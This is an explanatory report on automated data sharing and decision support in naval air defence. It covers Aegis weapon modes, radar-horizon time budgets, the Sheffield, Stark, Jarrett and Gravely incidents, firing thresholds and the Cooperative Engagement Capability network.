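# Automated data exchange and decision support in fast naval combat: speed gains and oversight risks

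## How a warship identifies and engages a target, and how much time it has

Naval air defence means finding the aircraft and missiles around a ship, identifying whose they are, and shooting down the hostile ones before they hit. In the Second World War, crews did this with radar screens, plotting boards and voice radio. Navies have since moved much of this work to computers, largely because anti-ship missiles became too fast for crews to handle by passing messages across a room. A modern anti-ship missile can fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar until about the last minute of its flight.

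Ships and aircraft share position data automatically over radio networks, and software helps officers decide what to shoot at. In some settings, the software also fires. This saves time, but a wrong identification or a badly written rule takes effect as quickly as a correct one, and the officer responsible for the shot may have only seconds to notice the error.

The best documented system of this sort is Aegis, the US Navy combat system that joins radar, computers and missiles. It first went to sea in 1983, and *Army of None*, a 2018 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reported that more than eighty US warships carried it. Other navies have their own systems. *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system* (Ponsford, 2018), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, listed the Dutch-built Tacticos on more than 160 ships of 20 navies and BAE Systems' CMS-1 on Britain's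 Type 45 destroyers. But the United States publishes far more accident investigations, test reports and laboratory papers than other naval powers, so most of the evidence outsiders can check is American.

### The people in the combat information center

A warship's crew monitors sensors and controls weapons from the combat information center (CIC). Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, described the eleven-person air-defence team on an Aegis cruiser that protects a carrier group. One person runs the main radar, one listens for radar emissions from other aircraft and ships, one challenges unknown aircraft, one operates the data links, and one keeps track of friendly aircraft. Two coordinators, one for the ship and one for the group, direct the sorting of contacts and the use of weapons. They work under two tactical action officers, also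 one for the ship and one for the group, who lead the fight and make the major decisions. A missile systems supervisor fires on order, and a technician maintains the equipment.

According to *Army of None*, only the captain of an Aegis ship may switch on its automatic weapons rules, but the captain can delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer on watch.

Information about an aircraft usually passes through two or three people before it reaches the person who decides. Each handover takes a few seconds, and someone may mishear it.

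### One contact, from detection to the check of the result

Every weapon system must detect, locate, classify and track a target, then choose a weapon and neutralize the target, according to *The Fire Control Problem*, a Navy training text from Integrated Publishing. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, sorts the equipment into three broader groups, for detection, control and engagement.

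The ship's main radar detects the target. It steers its beams electronically, without a turning antenna, and software picks out the echoes that look like real objects. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) lists the radar's capacity as more than 100 targets. Watermolen (2025) reported in *The shield of the fleet* that machine learning now speeds up noise filtering. The radar operator adjusts the radar to the conditions, because rain, rough sea, jamming and transmissions from friendly ships can all hide an echo or break it up.

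The computer needs several echoes to work out an object's course and speed. It then opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, course, speed, height and assigned identity. An Aegis computer named Command and Decision merges data from several sensors into that record. People used to do far more of this work. *Division Officer Training*, a manual for an older generation of ships, describes a surface tracker, an air tracker and an identification operator, with a supervisor who is responsible for the accuracy of what they enter.

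Each track gets a track number, which crews and computers use to refer to it. Software can change a track's number or reuse it for another object, so an officer who asks about a number he heard half a minute ago may get a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. In earlier Navy research cited by Calfee and Rowe, officers under stress also forgot track numbers and mixed them up.

The destroyer also holds tracks of objects that its own radar has never detected. They arrive by tactical data link, a radio network over which units automatically exchange tracks and orders; Link 11 is the older American and allied standard and Link 16 the newer. What travels over such a link is a finished track, with the identity that somebody on the sending ship gave it. (A separate US network passes on the radar measurements themselves, unfiltered, as its developers explained in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*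 (1995).)

The crew must now identify the object. Its quickest tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A valid code is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly or civilian, but the lack of a reply is much less informative, because the aircraft may be hostile or its transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. The team therefore weighs other signs as well. Calfee and Rowe report a study by Liebhaber and Smith in which air-defence officers matched contacts against mental templates built from twenty-two factors, including radar emissions, height, speed, point of origin and flight profile. Software can collect these and apply simple rules to them, but in the team that Calfee and Rowe modelled, the group's tactical action officer still makes the major classifications. If time allows, the crew warns the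 aircraft by radio.

Some of the most useful evidence may never reach the screen. In *The Future of Navy Combat Systems*, McGrath complained that American ships kept intelligence in a separate secure compartment, away from the CIC, and that when anyone combined it with the CIC's data, it was mostly watch-standers doing so in their heads. He was referring to secret and off-ship intelligence, since radar data was already merged automatically.

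Once the team judges the object hostile, software ranks it among the other threats. An operator picks a weapon, and the weapon control computer calculates when to launch and where the interceptor can meet its target. Someone then gives the order to fire, and that person also has duties under the law of armed conflict. *Army of None* describes a further physical step on Aegis ships, where the tactical action officer must turn a keyed fire-inhibit switch from red to green before any voltage can reach the missiles.

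In flight, the interceptor receives course corrections from the main radar. Near the end, a second radar with a narrower beam illuminates the target so the interceptor can home on the reflection. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains the fleet's ships, describes this fire-control radar as the last link in the chain. An Aegis system has four of them, according to Ponsford. The crew can still order the interceptor to destroy itself. The sensors then show whether the shot worked. In an example from Integrated Publishing's training text, the radar follows a stricken aircraft down to the sea as its emissions stop. If the target keeps flying, the crew has to fire again, with less time than before.

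### Doctrine statements and the Aegis settings

A doctrine statement is a rule that the crew enters into the combat system in advance. The system then classifies or engages any track that meets the rule's conditions. In an invented example, the system treats a track as hostile if it is below 30 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, closing on the ship and not answering IFF. Such rules also govern the radar.

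The officers and senior sailors who work with Aegis start drafting these rules months before a deployment, based on the missiles and traffic they expect to meet, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives in the region, the crew runs the rules with the firing key at red or removed to see whether any local traffic would have triggered a launch. Some sets of rules are for quiet periods, when the team has time to look at each contact, and others are for saturation, when more missiles arrive than the team can handle.

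For weapons there are four settings, and a captain can mix them, with one for aircraft, say, and another for cruise missiles.

| Aegis setting | What the software does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Keeps the track and supports the crew's calculations | Choose the target, work through the firing steps, fire |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and fire |
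| Auto SM | Automates more of the process | Take a positive action before any launch |
| Auto-Special | Engages any track that meets the set conditions | Nothing, though a person can stop the engagement |

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the usual terms for two kinds of human control. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for a person to approve each engagement, as an Aegis ship does in Auto SM mode. Auto-Special mode puts the human "on the loop", which means the machine proceeds unless the person supervising it intervenes.

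Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, had a team of sailors demonstrate all four settings for *Army of None* against simulated targets. In manual, the crew went from target to launch in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missile launched within a few seconds of the officer turning the key. Each shot was at a single track that everybody in the room knew was hostile, so the times measure the firing procedure and give very little indication of how long a crew needs to be sure that a target is hostile. Galluch said that he had sailed the Gulf for months with no weapons doctrine active, and that manual control works for one or two threats. He worried about facing boats, helicopters and several missiles at once with ten or twelve people on watch, when "you can miss things coming in."

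With Auto-Special, the captain judges a category of target in advance by choosing the conditions it must meet, testing them and switching them on. This arguably keeps human judgement but moves it earlier, and Galluch describes the aim as "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". However, the captain has not judged the particular object that later meets the conditions, so the arrangement depends on that object being the kind of target the captain had in mind.

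### Sharing, recommending and engaging

People speak of "automation" in a CIC as if it were one thing. It covers at least three, and they go wrong differently.

Automatic data sharing can spread one ship's mistake to the others, though it does not itself fire weapons. If a frigate wrongly labels an airliner hostile and shares the track, four other ships may display the same hostile symbol. An officer who sees it may take it for four confirmations when only one ship has made a judgement. Delays and conflicting track numbers add errors that no single ship made.

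A decision aid is software that ranks, explains or advises but does not itself fire a weapon. Any harm depends on how a person responds to it, since they may follow bad advice or reject good advice. Under time pressure, there can be little difference between approving a recommendation and not objecting to it.

When software engages targets, a wrong rule or a wrong track leads directly to a launch, possibly a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces (friendly fire). The software can also launch again at the next object that fits its criteria.

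A single switch can determine whether a ship's combat system recommends an engagement or carries it out. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, made for ships without Aegis, combines radar, IFF and electronic-warning data into tracks and ranks the threats. Integrated Publishing's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* explains that the system then either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the attacker or launches decoys. Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that many ships carry as a last defence, has the same two modes. In manual mode, it recommends an engagement and an operator fires. In automatic mode, according to Integrated Publishing, the gun's program selects the target, fires and determines whether the target was destroyed. Both modes use the same sensing and sorting, so a false track that produces a false recommendation in manual mode will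 cause the system to fire in automatic mode.

### The time budget

How long all this may take depends first on geometry. From an antenna at height h, the line that just grazes the sea is √(2Rh) long, where R is the radius of the earth. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the true radius, about 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres the expression becomes 4.12√h. The missile has a horizon of its own, so the two distances add up:

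radar horizon (km) ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 31 seconds. These times are upper limits, since a radar may well fail to distinguish a small missile from clutter as soon as it clears the horizon.

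A taller mast gives only limited extra warning, because the distance to the radar horizon grows with the square root of antenna height. Ten more metres of height add 14 seconds against the slower missile and under 5 against the faster one. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres has a line of sight to the same missile from about 235 km, which is a large part of why navies want to send ships data from elsewhere.

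The table subtracts the time needed for the rest of the sequence. Only the top row is calculated from the geometry. The deductions are assumed, plausible round figures, and real values vary by ship and are often secret.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 | 31 |
| Last 5 km, kept as a safety margin | −17 | −6 |
| Interceptor's flight out to 5 km, averaging 700 m/s | −7 | −7 |
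| Detection and a firm track | −8 | −8 |
| Identification | −10 | −10 |
| Order, key and launch | −5 | −5 |
| Left for judgement | 45 | −5 |

With the slower missile, the crew has 45 seconds to decide, which is tight but workable. The faster missile doesn't leave enough time for the full sequence unless the crew accepts a compromise, such as letting it come within 2 km before the interceptor meets it. They would then have just under 3 seconds to decide.

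The experts whom Calfee and Rowe interviewed estimated that a quick decision-maker takes up to 10 seconds and a cautious one up to 30, with all times in each range equally likely. These are estimates for a simulation, not measurements from combat. If they are right, the quick officer would decide within the 3 seconds about one time in four, and the cautious officer less than one time in ten.

Software cannot change the horizon or the speed of the incoming missile, but it can shorten the 23 seconds spent on tracking, identifying and ordering. Halving that time would turn the 5-second deficit in the fast case into 6 or 7 seconds of spare time, even with the 5 km margin restored. Automating the preparatory work, but not the decision itself, can therefore give an officer time to decide, provided the faster identification is also correct.

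A crew would also want time to fire again if the first interceptors miss. Calfee and Rowe's model, which simplifies performance to avoid classified data, gives each interceptor a 70 per cent chance of a hit and allows two per target at a time. If the two shots are independent, at least one hits 91 per cent of the time. Against four incoming missiles, that leaves roughly a one in three chance that at least one missile gets past the first two shots fired at it. If the interceptors fail, the ship can use its Phalanx gun, which has a range of one nautical mile in the model. The slower missile crosses that distance in about 6 seconds and the faster in about 2. If a person had to approve each burst, the gun would offer almost no defence, which is the strongest argument for an automatic mode.

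A high-flying aircraft leaves a crew more time than a sea-skimming missile does. By the same formula, an aircraft at 4,000 metres comes over the horizon about 280 km away, and at 200 metres per second it takes 23 minutes to arrive. Crews who detect it early have time to query it, warn it and look again.

### Automation bias, brittleness and the time to correct a mistake

A person in or on the loop is a safeguard only if that person can tell that something is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence without an adequate check, can prevent this. An officer who assumes that no missile is coming because no alarm has sounded commits an error of omission. It is an error of commission if he orders a launch because the screen shows a hostile symbol, although the aircraft is climbing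 away from the ship.

The machine's weakness is brittleness, which means it performs well in expected conditions but fails abruptly outside them. The invented doctrine statement above would work well against cruise missiles, but the same rule would mark as hostile a friendly jet returning low and fast with a dead transponder. A sailor who knew that jets were due back might hesitate, but the system would not, because its rule contains nothing about returning jets.

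Scharre measures the risk by the damage a system can do between when it starts to fail and when a person corrects it. In supervised operation that interval is never zero, because the supervisor has to recognise that the behaviour is wrong and then decide how to respond. With Auto-Special the whole engagement may take only a few seconds. In Galluch's demonstrations the tactical action officer kept a hand on the key throughout and turned it back to red as soon as the missile launched. Turning the key back prevents another launch, but for the missile already in the air, someone has to recognise the mistake and order an abort before it reaches its target.

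## Warnings missed and guns on automatic: Sheffield, Stark, Jarrett and Gravely

A time budget assumes that the crew starts work as soon as it has a warning. On the British destroyer Sheffield in 1982 and the American frigate Stark in 1987, the officers on watch made little use of warnings that came early enough to be of some help. The two attacks, which killed 57 sailors, are a good argument for giving machines more of the work. But in 1991 an automatic gun on the frigate Jarrett reportedly fired at a decoy and hit a friendly battleship. In 2024 a gun of the same type reportedly stopped a missile about a mile from the destroyer Gravely.

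### HMS Sheffield, 4 May 1982

Sheffield was in the South Atlantic for Britain's war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands. An Argentine patrol aircraft detected the destroyer just after 07:50 local time and kept track of it, according to Key Military's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy*. Two Super Étendard jets took off at 09:45, each with one Exocet, a sea-skimming anti-ship missile. They met a tanker aircraft, received target information from the patrol aircraft and checked it with their own radars. At about 11:00 they fired from low altitude and turned for home. The attack killed 20 crew members and injured 26.

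Britain published a censored version of the board of inquiry's report in 2006 and declassified the full text in 2017. The Guardian summarized the findings that October (archived by News Sniffer). A transmission to another vessel had blanked out the radar that could have detected the jets. The nearby destroyer Glasgow detected them and gave warning, but the principal warfare officer in Sheffield's operations room (the British equivalent of a CIC) failed to react. The board attributed this "partly" to inexperience and more to "inadequacy". The anti-air warfare officer had left the room for a coffee. When his colleagues called him back, he did not believe that Super Étendards could reach the ship, because he had misread an intelligence assessment that came aboard in "a sizeable and daunting bundle" of paper. The officers on the bridge were "mesmerised" by the sight of the approaching missiles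 and did not warn the rest of the ship.

UK Defence Journal's *Peace and the Royal Navy* adds that the captain was a submariner and his deputy a helicopter pilot, and that neither was in the operations room. It also quotes the board's judgement that with quick and correct reactions "it might have been possible to frustrate the attack". This cautious wording leaves open whether a well-run operations room would have saved the ship.

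With an automatic data link, Glasgow's contact would have appeared on Sheffield's displays even while Sheffield's own radar was blanked out, without anyone having to hear a voice report and plot it. But Sheffield's officers did get the warning, and an officer who does not react to a spoken report may not react to a symbol either.

Automation might also have failed to correct the mistake about the jets' range. Software that ranks threats uses a figure for how far an enemy aircraft can reach, which somebody has to enter. If that figure had come from the officer who misread the intelligence, the program would have ranked the two jets as no danger.

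### How the Phalanx gun chooses a target

Sheffield had no gun that could engage a missile by itself, but the three American ships in this section had Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that shares a mount with its own radars and computer. A search radar looks for objects near the ship. The computer calculates whether an object is approaching, how fast, and whether its path leads to the ship, then compares the results with preset limits. If the object qualifies, a second radar tracks it and the gun fires. The second radar also tracks the bullets, so the computer can measure how far they miss by and correct the aim. Phalanx selects targets by how they move and does not query IFF.

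According to the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, the Phalanx of the 1980s fired 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last nautical mile in 6 seconds, in which the gun could fire at most about 300 rounds.

Besides its automatic mode and its manual mode, in which an operator has to fire, the gun has a stand-by setting.

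### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

Iraq and Iran were at war, and Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Persian Gulf to attack shipping. The United States was not a party to the war, but its warships patrolled there. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack on Stark within weeks. His findings of fact, in the copy the US Navy (2018) released, describe events in the ship's CIC almost minute by minute.

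In February, briefers had told the Stark's crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant risk. Captain Glenn Brindel attended another briefing on Iraqi attack flights the day before the attack. On the evening of the attack, a radar aircraft had given the Iraqi jet track number 2202, and the destroyer Coontz was reading out the jet's position over secure voice radio every three to five minutes.

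| Local time (approx.) | Iraqi jet | Aboard Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Heads south over the northern Gulf | Captain tells the tactical action officer to watch track 2202 |
| 20:50 | Still far to the northwest | Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet; nobody tells the tactical action officer |
| 20:55 | Still missing from Stark's displays | Captain asks why; an operator changes the radar's range setting |
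| 20:57 | | Captain goes to his cabin |
| 21:01 | Appears on Stark's radar | An operator begins a continuous track |
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles (80 km) away | Operator asks to send a radio warning; tactical action officer answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards Stark at 32.5 nautical miles (60 km) | Nobody in the CIC notices |
| 21:07 | Fires its first Exocet | Tactical action officer sees the turn, sends for the captain and orders an ensign to the weapons console |
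| 21:08 | Fires its second Exocet | Operator sends two radio warnings; a sailor goes outside to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | | Fire-control radar locks on to the jet; both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

Until 21:07 the watch treated the flight as routine. They expected the jet to pass no closer than 11 nautical miles and had organized themselves to collect data for a report they would have to file. At 21:02 the radar operator told the tactical action officer that the closest approach would be 4 nautical miles, but the watch carried on as before. The ship's second-in-command had come into the CIC on administrative business and was sitting at the weapons console when the ensign needed it. A sailor on the telephone in the CIC heard a lookout's shout of "missile inbound" but did not pass it to the tactical action officer.

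Stark fired nothing. Thirty-seven of the crew died, many in their sleeping quarters. The first missile did more damage than the second, even though its warhead failed to explode, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship.

Accounts of the Phalanx gun's setting differ. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel said the crew normally kept it in manual and was switching it to automatic when the first missile struck. This puzzled officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, because the gun "should have provided alarms" in manual mode. In the timeline of the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the gun into stand-by at about 21:08. Sharp, who had testimony and exhibits from a formal hearing, found that it was in stand-by throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to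 manual, which would explain why no one heard an alarm.

Stark's Phalanx gun might not have stopped the missiles even if someone had switched it to automatic at 21:07. It had intermittently failed one of its routine tests because of a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation, although the combat systems officer had told the captain that it would work in an emergency setting. The crew had not fired it since 22 March and was overdue for the monthly calibration firing. The missiles also came in about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and Stark held its course to the end. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the frigate never turned to a heading from which Phalanx could fire.

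The Navy blacked out Sharp's opinions in the released copy, but the press had reported the main ones in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times article *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that he blamed serious command deficiencies and concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". Brindel and his tactical action officer, Lieutenant Moncrief, received reprimands and left the Navy.

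That verdict fits most of the evidence, but Sharp also found a faulty gun and a broken automatic tracker, so even an alert crew would have had less working equipment than the ship was supposed to have.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 25 February 1991

During the Gulf War, Jarrett and other ships were protecting the battleship Missouri while it bombarded Iraqi-held territory. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that reflects radar and draws missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx gun, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff and hit Missouri.

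The most detailed official account is *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a US Department of Defense study of soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium, a metal used in some American ammunition. According to this account, Jarrett's gun "malfunctioned" when the ship was 2 to 3 miles from Missouri. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. All but one bounced off and left dents, because they had lost most of their speed on the way. The other went through thin metal and across a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

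An earlier version, the US Department of Defense's *TAB H*, refers to an "anomaly" instead of a malfunction, and neither version identifies a fault. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a program that checks an object's speed and path should reject it. Either the gun was defective or its limits were loose enough to admit something that was barely moving. A defective gun would need repair, but loose limits could affect every ship with the same settings.

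It is also unclear why Missouri launched the chaff. In the Pentagon's account, the battleship was responding to a real Iraqi Silkworm missile, which the British destroyer Gloucester shot down. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* confirms the Silkworm, the chaff and the interception, but does not mention Jarrett. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the accident later that day, after Gloucester had left. In this version, the destroyer Exeter saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, mistook it for a launch and told the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Missouri responded by launching chaff, which fell between the battleship and Jarrett.

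If The War Zone is right, there was no missile. One ship made a mistake, a second launched chaff in good faith because of it, and the automatic gun on a third fired at the chaff. The available accounts agree on the automatic setting, the chaff and the hits on Missouri, but they do not settle which version is correct.

A quick burst ends before a supervisor can stop it, so the crew's real chance to prevent the accident came earlier, when they chose the mode and could consider where friendly ships and their decoys might be.

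### USS Gravely, 30 January 2024

From late 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea, and American destroyers shot many of them down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region, announced that the destroyer Gravely had shot down an anti-ship cruise missile at about 23:30 Yemeni time on 30 January 2024, with no injuries or damage. The announcement did not specify the weapon Gravely used or the distance of the interception.

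Four American officials told CNN that USS Gravely's Phalanx gun had destroyed a Houthi missile within a mile of the ship, whereas destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at 8 miles or more (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). It was the first use of the gun in the campaign. A senior defence official confirmed the weapon and the distance in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

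Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or about 306 metres per second. At that speed, a missile takes 48 seconds to cover 8 nautical miles and 6 seconds to cover one. Gravely therefore had at least 40 seconds less than usual to respond.

None of these accounts explains why the missile got so close. The official who spoke to Military Times declined to say why the ship had used its last-ditch gun when it carried longer-range weapons, and he denied that the Houthis had become more sophisticated. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reported that it was unclear how the missile had got past the ship's Aegis defences. The radar may have detected it late, an interceptor may have missed, or the crew may have taken too long to be sure of what they were seeing. The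 Navy has also not said whether Phalanx was in automatic mode, though with 6 seconds left the crew could hardly have relied on anything else.

### Where to set the threshold for firing

Every crew has to decide how sure it must be before it fires. If it demands more certainty, it is more likely to be hit, as Stark was. If it demands less, it is more likely to hit the wrong thing, as Jarrett did. Suppose that p is the probability that an object is hostile, M the harm done by holding fire against a hostile one, and F the harm done by firing at a harmless one. Firing then does less expected harm when

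p > F / (F + M)

If the two harms are equal, the crew should fire when p is above 50 per cent. If hitting a harmless object is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 per cent.

But p depends on how many harmless objects are nearby. If a thousand aircraft fly near a ship and one of them means to attack, a rule that always catches the attacker and wrongly flags only one harmless aircraft in a hundred will still flag about ten harmless ones. A flagged aircraft then has roughly a one in eleven chance of being hostile, far too low to justify shooting. Very few harmless objects skim the waves towards a ship as a missile does, so an automatic setting is much easier to justify for Phalanx than for a long-range missile. The gun's short reach also limits the damage from a mistake, and the rounds that hit Missouri had nearly run out of energy.

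The same formula makes Stark's inaction hard to excuse. At 21:03 the radar operator wanted to send a radio warning, which would have done almost no harm if it proved needless. If a needless warning does a thousandth of the harm of a missed attack, it is worth sending whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1 per cent. Manning the weapons console, turning the ship and taking Phalanx out of stand-by would have done little more harm. The rules of engagement in force called for "graduated action as a situation develops" and included the statement "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

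The Navy modified those rules after the attack, and the crew of the cruiser Vincennes had Stark's example in mind when they entered the Gulf the following year. By then, at least some crews were setting the Phalanx gun differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship* describes how, in February 1988, a Silkworm missile flew towards a convoy that included the destroyer Chandler and the frigate Reuben James. Chandler's captain said he came within a minute or so of firing an interceptor, and that Phalanx was set to fire automatically if the missile came close. Neither ship fired. A senior officer said afterwards that firing would have been correct, but that the ships were "not incorrect" to hold back.

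Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Faster data can reduce both, because a crew that learns of an object sooner has more time to identify it. It would have helped Sheffield, at least in part. Stark already had the data. Its own radar had tracked the jet continuously for eight minutes, and it had been receiving voice reports for much longer. Its officers needed an alert that the track had changed. The jet turned at 21:05, and the tactical action officer noticed at about 21:07, as the jet launched its first missile. A program that recalculated the jet's closest approach with each new radar echo, and sounded an alarm when it fell from 4 nautical miles to almost zero, might have given him most of those two minutes to respond, provided he believed the alarm.

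Faster data would not have helped Jarrett, and if The War Zone's version is correct, it would have delivered Exeter's false alarm sooner. Telling Jarrett that the object in front of the gun was Missouri's chaff would have helped only if the gun's computer could use that information, or if a sailor had time to put the gun on hold.

How much an earlier track would have helped Gravely depends on details the Navy has not disclosed. If the ship's radar detected the missile late, a track from an aircraft overhead could have given the crew time to use a longer-range weapon. If the crew had already fired an interceptor and missed, an earlier track would have helped only by leaving time for another shot.

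## Cooperative Engagement Capability: ships that share raw radar measurements

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a network through which ships and radar aircraft share their radar measurements. Each ship's computer builds its own tracks from all of these measurements, so a ship can fire at a missile that its own radar has never detected. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory conceived CEC in the early 1970s, and the Navy tested a prototype at sea in 1990.

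The engineers had coastal waters in mind, where hills block a ship's radar, clutter hides small targets, and airliners fly through the area the ship is defending. An allied force might bring more than fifty sensors, each with a somewhat different view.

### From a radar echo to a shared track

An ordinary data link such as Link 16 carries finished tracks. The receiving ship can display these tracks but can do little to improve them, because the radar measurements behind them stay on the ship that sent them. The tracks are also slightly out of date. If a report is ten seconds old, a missile flying at 300 metres per second has since moved 3 km. When two ships report the same aircraft in slightly different places, the receiving computer has to work out whether there is one aircraft or two.

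With CEC, every ship does its own tracking. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a paper by the system's developers, explains that a ship starts sending measurements once its radar has at least a tentative track on a new object. It sends the range, bearing and elevation of each echo and, if the radar can measure it, how fast the object is approaching. It sends IFF replies in the same way. The measurements are "raw" in that they have not been smoothed or averaged, but ships do not share stray echoes that never form a tentative track.

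The ships exchange data over a special radio whose antenna electronically steers a narrow beam to one other ship at a time, in bursts lasting thousandths of a second. Atomic clocks keep the ships synchronized to within microseconds, and each ship calculates the same timetable of which ships communicate with each other. If something blocks one path, all the ships revise the timetable and route the data around the blockage without any action by an operator.

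Before a ship can use another ship's measurements, it has to correct for small errors in each ship's estimated position and radar orientation. The Navy calls this alignment "gridlock", and computers do it by comparing the ship's own measurements with those from other ships. Even a half-degree error in a radar's bearings puts an aircraft 30 km away about 260 metres to one side of its true position.

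The computer then combines the aligned measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. The paper does not give a formula, but the textbook rule is to weight each sensor by one over the square of its typical error. Suppose radar A is typically off by 50 metres and radar B by 100. A gets four-fifths of the weight and B one-fifth, and the combined position is typically off by about 45 metres, slightly less than with A alone.

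Since every ship runs the same calculation on the same data, every ship should arrive at the same tracks, and the system automatically gives each track the same number on every ship. This removes one source of the track-number mix-ups that occur on ordinary links. If a ship's own radar loses a target for a few seconds, the ship keeps receiving measurements from others in the network, whereas a lone ship's computer has to estimate the target's position by extending its last known course.

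### Firing at a target the ship has not seen

When a destroyer receives a track of a missile that its own radar has not picked up, and the track meets the ship's criteria for a threat, the combat system automatically directs the radar to look at that spot. This is called cueing. An electronically steered radar may then need only one look at full power to detect the missile, and a rotating radar may need one sweep instead of several. A radar that searches the whole sky has to ignore faint echoes, or it would report far too much noise, but it can accept fainter ones when cued to a specific spot. The developers reported that this greatly extended the range at which a ship picked up a target with its own radar.

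If the destroyer's radar still finds nothing, the destroyer can engage on remote data, launching and guiding its interceptor with another ship's measurements. The network has to deliver those measurements quickly and accurately enough for the weapon computer to use them like data from the destroyer's own radar.

Remote engagement has a physical limit. The Standard Missile-2, the interceptor of the 1990s, needs a beam illuminating its target at the end of its flight. In the basic form of remote engagement, the firing ship points that beam using the other ship's data, but the beam must still reach the target. The method therefore works against an incoming missile that jamming or clutter hides from the firing ship, or one that will have risen above the horizon by the time the interceptor arrives. If the incoming missile is still below the horizon at that point, another unit must illuminate it.

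### The value of a ship 30 km ahead

The lone ship in the earlier time budget had its antenna at 20 metres and could detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it was 27.6 km away. A second ship with the same antenna, stationed 30 km ahead towards the threat, can detect the missile when it is still 57.6 km from the first ship. Navies call a ship in this forward position a picket.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
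|---|---|---|
| Warning for a lone ship | 92 | 31 |
| Added by a picket 30 km ahead | 100 | 33 |
| Total warning | 192 | 64 |
| Left for judgement, lone ship | 45 | −5 |
| Left for judgement, with the picket's data | 145 | 28 |

The warning time slightly more than doubles. Against the faster missile, the crew goes from no decision time to nearly half a minute. The last two rows use the same assumed times for tracking, identification, launch and flight as the earlier budget.

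The result also assumes that the missile flies straight over the picket at constant speed, that the picket's radar detects it as soon as it clears the horizon, and that the network adds no noticeable delay. If the missile passes 20 km to one side of the picket, the gain against the slower missile falls from 100 seconds to 71. If it passes more than 27.6 km away, the picket's radar never detects it.

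The picket can't go much further ahead either, because CEC's radio also needs a line of sight. Two antennas at 20 metres can reach each other over about 37 km, and beyond that the ships need a relay. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres can relay the data and also watch for missiles. Its line of sight to the missile is 235 km, which the missile takes 13 minutes to cover at 300 metres per second.

A crew could use some of the extra time for an earlier shot instead. To meet the slower missile at 27.6 km, where the ship's own illuminating beam can first reach it, an interceptor averaging 700 metres per second must fly for 39 seconds. Tracking, identification and the order to fire take another 23 seconds, which leaves 38 of the extra 100 seconds for judgement. If the shot misses, the ship still has the 92 seconds it would have had alone, and it already has a track. An earlier shot isn't possible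 against the faster missile, because the interceptor would have to launch 6 seconds before the picket detected the missile.

### Trials at sea, 1993 to 1996

The first formal tests began in September 1993 with one destroyer, Kidd, and a land site near Norfolk, Virginia. By April 1994 the Navy had put CEC on four more ships: the carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower, the Aegis cruisers Anzio and Cape St. George, and the amphibious ship Wasp. They had four types of combat system between them. The group sailed off Virginia, where airliners and aircraft from nearby bases crowded the displays, and in some runs the testers added heavy jamming. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* reports that all the ships computed the same picture and the network kept track of targets behind the jamming because the ships observed them from different directions.

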